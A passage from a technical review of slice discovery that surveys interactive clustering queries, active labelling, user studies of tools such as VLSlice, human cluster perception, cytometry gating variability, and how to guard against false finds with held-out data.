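for $n$ images in $k$ true groups, where $\delta_u$ counts the extra pieces into which the true groups are broken. The user may request a merge only if at least a share $\eta$ of each of the two groups comes from the same true group, and $\eta$ must be above one half. With 10,000 images, five true groups and three extra pieces, the limit is 64 merge requests if $\eta$ is 0.9 and about 160 if it is 0.6. These are worst cases, so a user may need far fewer.

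Stability is a strong assumption for failure regions. It would require the cats in ties to be more similar, on average, to ties on hangers than to any set of photographs of ties with people. In the evenly filled area with a failing corner, photographs just inside the corner are closer to their neighbours outside it than to those on its far side. A ring around a core also violates stability if similarity depends on straight-line distance. If the ring has a radius of 1, each point on it is at a distance of 1 from the core but about 1.27, on average, from the rest of the ring.

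Awasthi and colleagues tested a simpler version of their splitting method on real data from Google, which groups records that describe the same business. They took 20 groups that wrongly contained several businesses and counted a split as correct if it kept all the records of each business on the same side. Their method split 19 of the 20 groups correctly. A relative of k-means with two centres split 13 correctly, and two methods based on a graph of similarities split 12 and 3 correctly. The method that got only 3 right favours halves of similar size, much as k-means does.

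Their test of the full procedure used posts from 20 online forums, and a program generated the requests from the true labels. In the easiest setting, the researchers had removed the four least typical posts from each forum, which left about 200, and about 95% of these started in the right group. The program often needed fewer than 100 requests to finish, but only roughly ten posts had started in the wrong group. A person who could spot those ten would finish sooner by moving them one at a time.

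Outliers caused the most trouble because they joined the tree near its root, so the algorithm kept splitting them off and merging them back without getting closer to the true groups. A more robust way of building the tree helped. Given the trouble with outliers, split and merge requests may not help much with scattered regions such as the frisbees.

### Asking whether two images belong together

*Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David, 2016) reduced the user's task to saying whether two points belong to the same cluster. Its method can recover the tight region of 50 points at 8*s* that k-means merged into a cloud of 10,000.

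A person assigns randomly chosen points to groups until one group has enough points for the algorithm to estimate its centre. Here that group will almost certainly be the cloud. The algorithm then sorts all 10,050 points by their distance from the centre, and the person checks whether the point halfway down the list belongs to the cloud. It does, so they check the point three quarters of the way down, and the search keeps halving the range. About 14 checks find the edge of the cloud, and the 50 points beyond it are the failure region.

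This works because the number of questions needed to find a group's edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. It also requires every point outside the group to be farther from the group's centre than every member is, by some fixed factor. If the edge is blurred, the answers don't change from yes to no at a single distance, so the search can stop at a misleading place.

*Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) drops the requirement for a gap, and the number of questions no longer depends on the size of the dataset. However, it assumes that the answers agree with the best k-means grouping. In the example, the best grouping with two centres cuts the cloud in half, so a person who answered based on what the images show would contradict that grouping.

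Curved groups need a different approach. *Exact Recovery of Clusters in Finite Metric Spaces Using Oracle Queries* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) links points that lie within a certain distance of each other. These links must connect each whole group, points from other groups must not come too close, and short paths between two members must stay inside the group. When these conditions hold, the algorithm can recover even groups that wrap around others, and the number of questions again grows slowly with the size of the dataset. A failure region split into several patches doesn't meet the first condition, because the links don't connect the patches.

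The algorithm also needs one known example from each group. Without these, the number of questions can grow in proportion to the number of points. If a region contains 50 of 10,050 points, someone would have to check about 600 random points to have a 95% chance of finding one from that region. Bressan and colleagues suggest asking people to pick an example out of a set instead, such as a picture of a car from a page of pictures. In slice discovery, a map or a ranked list of errors could also help people find a first example, even if its boundaries were wrong.

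The choice of points to ask about matters too. In *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries*, Li, Song and Zhang (2021) pick points with probability proportional to their squared distance from the centres found so far, which favours distant points. On a two-dimensional map, this would raise the chance of picking a point in the region at 8*s* from one in 201 to about one in seven. In an embedding with 128 dimensions, the advantage would disappear if the cloud were equally wide in every direction, because the cloud's own points would typically be more than 11*s* from the centre. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss small groups very close to large ones, which is where an absorbed failure region is likely to be.

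### Asking how fine the groups should be

Pairwise questions are slow when an algorithm has cut the data too finely everywhere. *LevelFirst* (Ma, 2026) starts with broader questions. A vision-language model gives each group a specific name, such as "fire truck", and a general one, such as "truck". The user looks at three general names and says whether the specific names under each are one kind of thing or several. The majority answer sets the default for the rest of the collection, and the user then answers seven questions about merging pairs of groups.

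Ma tested this on 26 image sets with known classes, using a program to derive the answers from the labels. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the sets, and were taken before a final automatic clean-up.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| K-means, given the true number of classes | 53.0 |
| Groups based on specific names, no answers | 66.3 |
| Ten questions about merging pairs | 72.9 |
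| Three broad questions and seven about pairs | 75.4 |

Comparing the last row with the named groups measures the user's contribution more fairly than comparing it with k-means, which had no help from the vision-language model. Ten answers added 9.1 points over the named groups, but the gain fell to 4.6 points when each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong.

These were ordinary classes, not failure regions, and answering the questions can only determine which of two levels of naming to use or whether to merge groups. If the vision-language model never gives underwater tench their own name, no answer will separate them from other tench.

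### Asking about the least certain examples

In Active Slice Discovery, a person answers questions about single examples, and the answers train a small classifier to recognise members of the failure region. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPT-5's incorrect answer that Montreal is farther north than London. The system might next select a question about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person would confirm that the two errors are of the same kind, and the system would use that answer to choose the next example.

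The small classifier draws a boundary through the embedding, with likely members on one side. Under the "least confidence" rule, the system shows the user the example whose predicted probability of membership is closest to 50%, which usually lies near that boundary. The user labels it as a member or non-member, and retraining on that label adjusts the boundary. This refines the boundary in the full embedding, so the user doesn't depend on a two-dimensional map.

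A simple case shows why such questions are efficient. Suppose 1,000 comments lie along a line, with the region's members on the left and the rest on the right. After ten questions about random comments, the boundary could typically be anywhere in a stretch of about 180 comments. If each question is instead about the middle comment of the remaining stretch, ten questions narrow it to about one comment.

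Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which researchers use to train models to detect toxic language. They represented each comment by an embedding from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the regions, they used groups that the dataset already labels, including comments that mention women or Christians and comments that drew reader reactions such as "disagree".

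Their main results are for the "disagree" comments. The table shows each combination's highest accuracy in deciding whether a comment belonged to that group. A support vector machine is a simpler classifier that here separates the two sides with a flat boundary.

| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
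| Llama embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used only 2% of the available labels, but it came from a neural network that needed careful tuning. Someone with only 250 labels would have few to set aside for this. The figures are also the highest scores reached on the test data, so a user deciding when to stop without test results would probably do somewhat worse.

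Rules that select uncertain examples for a person to label did better than random selection or rules that seek variety. Three uncertainty-based rules performed well, but their results are not independent evidence, because for a yes-or-no question all three treat a predicted probability of 50% as the most uncertain and rank the examples in the same order.

The number of labels needed also depended on the type of region. With the support vector machine, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. For "disagree" and "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about Christians share obvious words, while people can disagree with a comment on any subject.

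Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of comments that belong to the region, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. If 20% of comments were in the "disagree" group, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time. A classifier with 85.8% accuracy would make 142 mistakes in 1,000 comments. It could miss 100 of the 200 members and wrongly include 42 other comments. The group it returned would then have 70% precision and cover only half the region, so it would not count as a discovery under SpotCheck's 80% thresholds.

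The experiment also skipped the hardest part of slice discovery, which is finding the region, because the researchers had chosen it beforehand. Dataset labels replaced a live annotator, so every answer followed a fixed definition. The researchers don't report how often a toxicity model fails on the "disagree" comments, so these may not be a failure region. The results show that a few answers can help extend a known property to more examples, but not that people can find the property this way.

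Asking a person about examples near the boundary may also miss separate patches of the region. If the first examples are all ties on hangers, the classifier may place cats in ties outside the region with high confidence, so the person is never asked about them.

### What people did with real tools

The closest test with real users is a study of VLSlice (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023), a tool built to look for biases in CLIP. The user enters two captions, such as "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". The tool selects the images that best match the first caption, 3,000 in the study. It then ranks them by how well they match each caption and calculates how many percentiles each image rises or falls from the first ranking to the second. Here, a large rise means CLIP associates the image with being a CEO.

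The tool clusters the images mainly by appearance, with a small weight for this change in rank. The user browses the clusters and picks images that share a property, such as people in suits. The tool then suggests similar clusters to add. It also offers "counterfactual" clusters, which look similar but change rank in the opposite direction. A plot shows whether images closer to the group's centre tend to change rank more.

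The counterfactual clusters help users avoid partial groups, such as Domino's group of men with glasses. Given a group of men with glasses, VLSlice suggested more men with glasses, while its counterfactual clusters showed women with glasses. The equivalent for a failure region would be to show similar images that the model gets right, which would also make a user less likely to collect only the model's mistakes.

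Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 people with machine learning experience to use either VLSlice or a plain list of images sorted by change in rank. Participants had 15 minutes for each of two tasks, one about people and CEOs and one about houses and "nice" houses. The table gives averages per participant.

| Measure | People: list | People: VLSlice | Houses: list | Houses: VLSlice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
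| Groups found | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Images collected | 107 | 141 | 87 | 211 |
| Coherence score | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Images missed | 90 | 54 | 41 | 70 |

For the coherence score, annotators looked at up to eight images from a group and tried to spot any that the researchers had swapped in from elsewhere. A score of 1 would mean they always succeeded. To find missed images, annotators searched similar images outside the group for ones that belonged in it.

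VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task (p = 0.017), and their groups scored 0.215 higher on coherence (p = 0.006). The differences in the number of groups and in missed images could easily be due to chance. The tool helped people build larger and more coherent groups, but the study doesn't show that those groups left out fewer of the images that belonged in them.

Participants using the list commonly made the mistake of labeling a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A VLSlice user started with a similar group, noticed the problem from the suggestions, and began a separate search for women's formal clothes. Participants were still fairly confident in the groups they made with the list, rating their coherence at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for VLSlice.

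The comparison is weak evidence on whether human refinement beats automatic clustering, because people made the groups in both conditions. VLSlice users also had the clusters, a text search, the suggestions and the plot together, so the study can't separate the benefit of refining groups from the benefit of starting with clusters. Nobody knew the true groups, because the task was to find associations in CLIP rather than errors measured against correct answers.

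Other tools offer similar operations, but there is less evidence that they help. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) runs k-means on roughly the 1–2% of texts with the highest loss, shows them on a map and uses a language model to name each cluster. The user can change the loss threshold and the number of clusters. In a case study of restaurant and business reviews, trying several numbers of clusters turned up reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience and had a good one. There was no user study. *Perspectives* (2026) lets humanities scholars correct clusters of documents directly on a map. *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* (Li, 2026) tested merging and hiding groups of texts using fixed rules instead of users. The remaining groups overlapped less, which was almost guaranteed because one rule merged the most similar groups.

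*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) compares people and algorithms more directly. Its tool, AdaVision, lets a user guide a search for topics on which an image model fails. For six ImageNet classes, including bananas and wine bottles, models failed much more often on the topics people found with AdaVision than on Domino's topics, where failure rates were close to the models' ordinary rates. Between a third and three fifths of Domino's topics made no sense, depending on how Domino generated the descriptions. However, one of AdaVision's developers ran some of the sessions, and the true failure regions were unknown. The users also searched for new topics instead of correcting Domino's groups.

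No published study appears to have compared human refinement with automatic clustering on failure regions known in advance. The closest evidence is that researchers could separate merged regions by eye on eight of ten SpotCheck maps.

### A refinement session, step by step

An example with invented numbers shows how the operations work together. Suppose a hair-colour classifier is right on 80% of blond faces. A developer searches 3,000 of these faces for failure regions and holds out another 3,000. The clustering algorithm returns a group of 120 faces, of which the classifier gets only 50% right.

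The developer finds 50 men, 40 women playing sports and 30 other women in the group. No single description fits, so the developer draws a line through a gap on the map. One side has 46 men, 4 women playing sports and 12 other women. The other has 4 men, 36 women playing sports and 18 other women.

The developer then moves the stray men and athletes to the right side and removes the 30 other women. The developer should not see the model's answers during this step, because they might be tempted to remove the faces that the model got right, which would make any group look like a failure region.

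Next, the developer looks for members that the algorithm left out, by checking each group's nearest neighbours in the embedding and searching with the words "man" and "sport". This adds 30 men, 24 of whom the model got right, and 20 athletes, 17 of whom it got right. Finally, a colleague who can't see the model's answers picks out every face in the held-out data that fits each description.

| Stage | Men | Accuracy | Women playing sports | Accuracy |
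| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After splitting and sorting | 50 | 40% | 40 | 45% |
| After adding missing members | 80 | 55% | 60 | 58% |
| Held-out data | 75 | 56% | 55 | 78% |

The failures in both groups look less serious once the missing members are added. The algorithm used the model's confidence when forming groups, so it tended to leave out faces that the model handled well. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, models that do badly on a group found by slice discovery often don't do badly on the complete set of examples that fit the group's description.

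On the held-out data, the model is right on 42 of the 75 men, with a 95% interval of 45–67%, so blond men are very probably a failure region. It is right on 43 of the 55 athletes, with an interval of 66–87%, which includes the 80% average. Both groups from the split are easy to describe, but the developer has good evidence of failure only for the blond men.

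## How far can a human-drawn boundary be trusted?

The women playing sports in that example looked like a failure region until the developer checked held-out data. Johnson and colleagues studied how often real groups mislead people in this way. Their 15 participants, all computer science students who knew some machine learning, looked at groups of photographs and described in words where the model seemed to fail. They did not redraw boundaries, but refinement depends on the same judgment, because a person deciding which photographs belong in a group needs some idea of what they have in common.

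### Descriptions that fit but are wrong

The model was a small network that recognised objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers planted no failures in it. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four groups of randomly chosen errors. Three participants saw the top 20 photographs from each of these 60 groups, with red borders around the model's errors, but did not know which method had produced the group. Each participant wrote one description per group that fitted as many of the photographs as possible, which gave 180 hypotheses about where the model fails.

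To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching photographs. They dropped 44 hypotheses that had fewer than 15 matches, which left 136.

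The table shows the share of correct hypotheses in this main test and in two variations. The first variation compares the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The second also changes the search to rank photographs by how much better they fit the description than they fit the plain phrase.

| Source of the group | Main test | Compared with all photographs | Different search as well |
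| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino's gain over random errors was statistically significant in all three versions (p = 0.0007 in the main test), while PlaneSpot's was not significant in any. The analysis treated the hypotheses as independent, although three people had described each group. That probably doesn't change the conclusion about Domino, because Domino's lead in the main test would be about 2.6 standard errors even if each method's 20 groups counted as only 20 observations.

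The ranking of the methods is therefore fairly reliable, but the share of correct descriptions is not. Across all three kinds of group, that share was 51% in the main test, 37% in the first variation and 68% in the second. The photographs also came from the set that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been in the groups that participants saw. Any such overlap would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

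The results provide the least evidence about narrow failure regions. The 15-match rule removed nine hypotheses based on random errors but at least 16 based on each algorithm's groups, probably because those groups led people to write more specific descriptions.

How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. Participants matched about 13 of the 20 photographs in a group to their description for Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with about nine for random errors. But among the algorithms' groups, descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. The rank correlation between fit and correctness was 0.06, which, with about 85 hypotheses, rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

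Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for groups with many errors and can therefore return an unrepresentative sample, as in the example of zebras with people. Removing photographs that don't fit the description makes such a group more coherent, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. The researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were, so the test was not especially strict. But they told the annotators to treat "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different, so some of the disagreements may have been slight.

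Some disagreement may have come from merged groups. In a pilot study, people often described two groups joined by "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The researchers then told participants in the main study to describe only one group. Someone with a tool for splitting groups could have used both observations.

### Where people see clusters

A person who draws on a map also has to decide where a cluster ends. In *HPSCAN*, Hartwig, v. Onzenoodt and colleagues (2023) asked 384 people to colour the clusters in 1,464 scatterplots, with at least five people colouring each plot. The plots showed real government data reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE or PCA. Participants could leave a point black if it seemed to belong to no cluster.

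The researchers measured agreement by considering every pair of points. If $S_{ij}(a)$ is 1 when person $a$ puts points $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, the agreement between two people on a plot of $N$ points is

$$1-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|S_{ij}(a)-S_{ij}(b)\right|$$

Average agreement was 81.9%, about what two people would score if one saw a single cluster and the other split off a tenth of the points. Agreement also varied a lot between plots. Of the 1,171 plots set aside to train a model, 448 had agreement of at least 90%, but 288 were below 70%, including 23 below 50%.

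Disagreement about small groups barely affects this measure. Each plot had 512 points, so if one person circles ten of them as a separate cluster and another includes them in a large one, the two people still agree on about 96% of pairs. Average agreement can therefore be high even when people disagree about whether a small failure region exists.

People also merge clusters. In *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (Quadri and Rosen, 2020), 40 people counted the clusters in artificial plots. Their answers averaged 3.74 below the number generated, with a standard deviation of 3.00. Many of the generated clusters overlapped, so a lower count was often reasonable. A model based on how densely the dots covered the plot came within 0.2 clusters of people's answers on average, though the researchers had fitted it to those same answers. If people mainly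 respond to visible density, they will have the same trouble as a density-based algorithm in separating a failure region from its surroundings when there is no gap around it.

Even the size of a plot can affect how people group its points. Yang, Jeon and Seo (2024), in *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering*, had 20 people draw loops around clusters in plots 50 or 350 pixels wide, and the number of clusters they outlined differed between the two sizes. The direction of the difference is unclear because the paper's introduction reports fewer clusters in large plots, while its results section reports more.

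Software may be able to warn users about ambiguous maps. *CLAMS* (Jeon, Quadri and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that estimates how much people will disagree about the clusters in a scatterplot. The program predicted disagreement better than common clustering techniques did and about as well as human annotators. The study behind it included only 18 people and 60 artificial plots.

In all these experiments, people saw only dots. Someone looking for failure regions can open the photographs, which should settle many doubts about individual points. They help less when the property is gradual, such as how far an object is from the camera.

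### Boundaries around cells

Cell biologists have long drawn boundaries by hand and have measured how much the results vary. A flow cytometer records the levels of chosen markers on each of many thousands of cells. An operator plots two of the markers and draws a boundary, called a gate, around the cells of interest. The operator then repeats the process on the cells inside the gate, using two other markers each time, until only the wanted type remains.

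Friedrich, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ConvexGating infers gating strategies from clusters in single cell cytometry data*, asked seven operators to sort the cells in the same five blood samples. Their labels agreed well overall, but not for every cell type. The researchers calculated the effective number of labels for each cell as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of submissions that gave the cell label $k$. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 2 if opinion splits evenly between two labels. It was 2 or more for dendritic cells and for two kinds of monocyte, the intermediate and non-classical ones.

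Like the baseball gloves, these monocytes have a blurred edge. One marker gradually decreases from one kind of monocyte to the next while another increases, so nothing in the plot shows where to cut. Early gates can also cause errors that later ones can't fix. Operators usually draw the T cell gate first, and any monocytes that fall inside it never reach the monocyte gate. A person who splits a map into large areas before looking for small groups could lose part of a failure region in the same way.

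*Standardizing Flow Cytometry Immunophenotyping Analysis from the Human ImmunoPhenotyping Consortium* (Finak, Langweiler and colleagues, 2016) compared results from nine laboratories that received the same cells and ready-made reagents. For nearly all cell types, results varied less between laboratories when a central team drew the gates, the boundaries used to separate cell groups, than when each laboratory drew its own. With central gating, the coefficient of variation was usually under 10% for large, clear groups, but higher for groups that had faint markers or needed several gates in a row. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of 15 institutions, in which the average variation between laboratories ranged from 17% to 44%. Most of that variation came from gating, even though experts had drawn the gates.

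Variation can be much greater for very rare cells. *Automated Analysis of Flow Cytometry Data to Reduce Inter-Lab Variation* (Pedersen, Chandran and colleagues, 2017) used data from 28 laboratories that had looked for T cells that recognise particular viruses. The rarest group made up about 0.01% of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells. Its coefficient of variation was 122% when each laboratory drew its own gates and 86% when one person drew them all. That difference was not statistically significant, and since variation was still high with one person drawing the gates, much of it had other sources, such as different stains.

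The same paper reports a test in which the right answer was known. Research on failure regions has no such test for hand-drawn boundaries. The researchers took a donor's blood cells, 1.7% of which were target cells, and diluted them in steps with cells from a donor who had none. Manual gating tracked the expected share down to samples with only one to five target cells. Two of the three programs they tried, FLOCK and ReFlow, became unreliable when target cells made up less than 0.01% of the sample, finding either too many or none.

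The third program, SWIFT, matched manual gating. It fits a Gaussian mixture, then splits and merges the components, and here a person drew gates around the resulting clusters. On the rarest group from the 28 laboratories, this combination varied significantly less than the laboratories' own gating. Pedersen and colleagues note that other programs did better than SWIFT in an earlier comparison that did not allow the manual step. The contrast is encouraging for human refinement, but it doesn't directly test the manual step because the two comparisons used different data.

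The dilution test shows that people can outline a very small group if it is clearly separate from the rest and they know where to look, which in this case they could learn from the undiluted sample. Rarity alone does not always make a group hard to find. In the consortium's data, automated gating worked well for regulatory T cells, which were among the rarest groups, and Finak and colleagues suggest that clear separation may matter more than abundance.

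Outlining failure regions differs from outlining cell populations in several ways. Each axis of a cytometry plot is a measured quantity that means much the same thing in the next sample, while the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning by themselves and change from run to run. Biologists usually know which cell type they want and can check the result independently, as Friedrich and colleagues did by sequencing the cells they had sorted. Someone searching for an unknown failure region has no list of types to work from, which probably makes disagreement worse. But that person can look at the photograph behind each point, whereas a cytometry operator sees only a dot.

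The consortium and the 28 laboratories also compared the share of cells inside a gate rather than which cells were in it, so two people could report the same share after outlining partly different cells. The lower variation when one person draws every gate shows that the gates are more consistent, but not that they are in the right place.

### How searching creates false finds

Even if everyone agrees on a boundary, the group inside it may contain many errors only by chance, like some of the 200 k-means groups in the earlier example. With the same 10% error rate everywhere but groups of only 20, the probability of six or more errors is

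$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{20}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{20-i}\approx 0.011$$

Someone who looks at 200 separate groups should therefore expect about two to have an apparent error rate of at least 30%, and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one such group.

A stricter threshold solves this problem when the list of groups is fixed. If the person requires nine errors out of 20 instead of six, the chance of any false find among the 200 groups falls to about 1%. However, the person will then usually miss real failure regions with an error rate of 30%.

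A hand-drawn boundary cannot be corrected this way, because nobody can count the shapes the person considered. Suppose the same 4,000 photographs lie along a line, and the person slides a frame holding 20 of them from one end to the other. The number of errors in the frame will rise from five to six on between nine and ten occasions, on average, although some of these finds will overlap. Simply moving the boundary produces about four times as many apparent failure regions as the 200 fixed groups did.

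On a map, the person can also change the boundary's shape. For example, a patch of 40 photographs with four errors has a 10% error rate, exactly the average. If the errors are near one side, a tighter boundary can leave out 20 correctly classified photographs and double the error rate to 20%.

Real failure regions tend to look worse than they are when a person first notices them. If a model is wrong on 20% of one kind of photograph, a person is more likely to notice the problem in a sample where the error rate happens to be 35% than in one where it happens to be 10%. As they gather more examples, the rate will tend to fall back towards 20%.

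### Testing on held-out data

The remedy is to fix the definition of the group before measuring the model's accuracy on examples that nobody used to find or draw it. The person can't have drawn the boundary around errors they had never seen. A false find with a true error rate of 10% has only a 1.1% chance of showing six or more errors in 20 new photographs, so a second test with that threshold would reduce the expected number of false finds from two to about 0.02.

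The main cost is that small regions leave few examples to test on. For a measured error rate $\hat p$ on $n$ held-out examples, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 25 examples and an error rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 59%. The last column of the table shows how many held-out photographs a developer would need in total if one in 200 belonged to the region.

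| Held-out examples from the region | Margin at a 40% error rate | Total held-out photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 points either way | 2,000 |
| 25 | 19 points | 5,000 |
| 50 | 14 points | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | 20,000 |

A small sample can show that a severe failure is real, but it can miss a milder one. Suppose the average error rate is 10% and the developer accepts a region as a failure only if it has at least six errors among 25 examples. A region with an average error rate will be accepted about 3% of the time, one with a 40% error rate 97% of the time, and one with a 20% error rate only 38% of the time. A rejected region may therefore still have twice the average error rate.

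Holding out data also makes small regions harder to find, because fewer of their examples remain on the map. Collecting new photographs from a written description, as Plumb and colleagues did for the tench, avoids this trade-off but takes more work.

The developer also has to identify which held-out examples belong to the group, and a biased search can distort the result. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of using CLIP to find photographs that matched five descriptions. The model was right on 47% of the human-confirmed matches from one search and 30% of those from the other. It is safer to draw held-out photographs at random and have someone label them without seeing the model's answers, though this takes a long time when the group is rare.

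Language models can do much of this labelling. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* describes a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier does badly on comments related to Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, so SemSlicer uses a language model to label every comment instead. The labels don't have to be perfect. If a fifth of the selected comments don't belong to the group, a true error rate of 40% will appear as about 34% when the rate elsewhere is 10%. Labelling mistakes that depend on a comment's difficulty would be more serious, because they could bias the measured error rate in either direction.

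Once a person uses held-out data to adjust the boundary, those data no longer provide an independent test of it. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people check and revise their hypotheses as they work. Such tools could prevent many wrong descriptions, but repeated checks also create chances for error. If someone tries 20 harmless descriptions on separate samples of 25 examples, and each description has a 3% chance of passing, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. The developer therefore needs a final set of examples that the tool never shows during the search.

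Passing the test does not show that the boundary is in the right place, because a group that covers only part of the failure region, such as Domino's men with glasses, can also pass. To catch this, the developer can test similar examples just outside the boundary.
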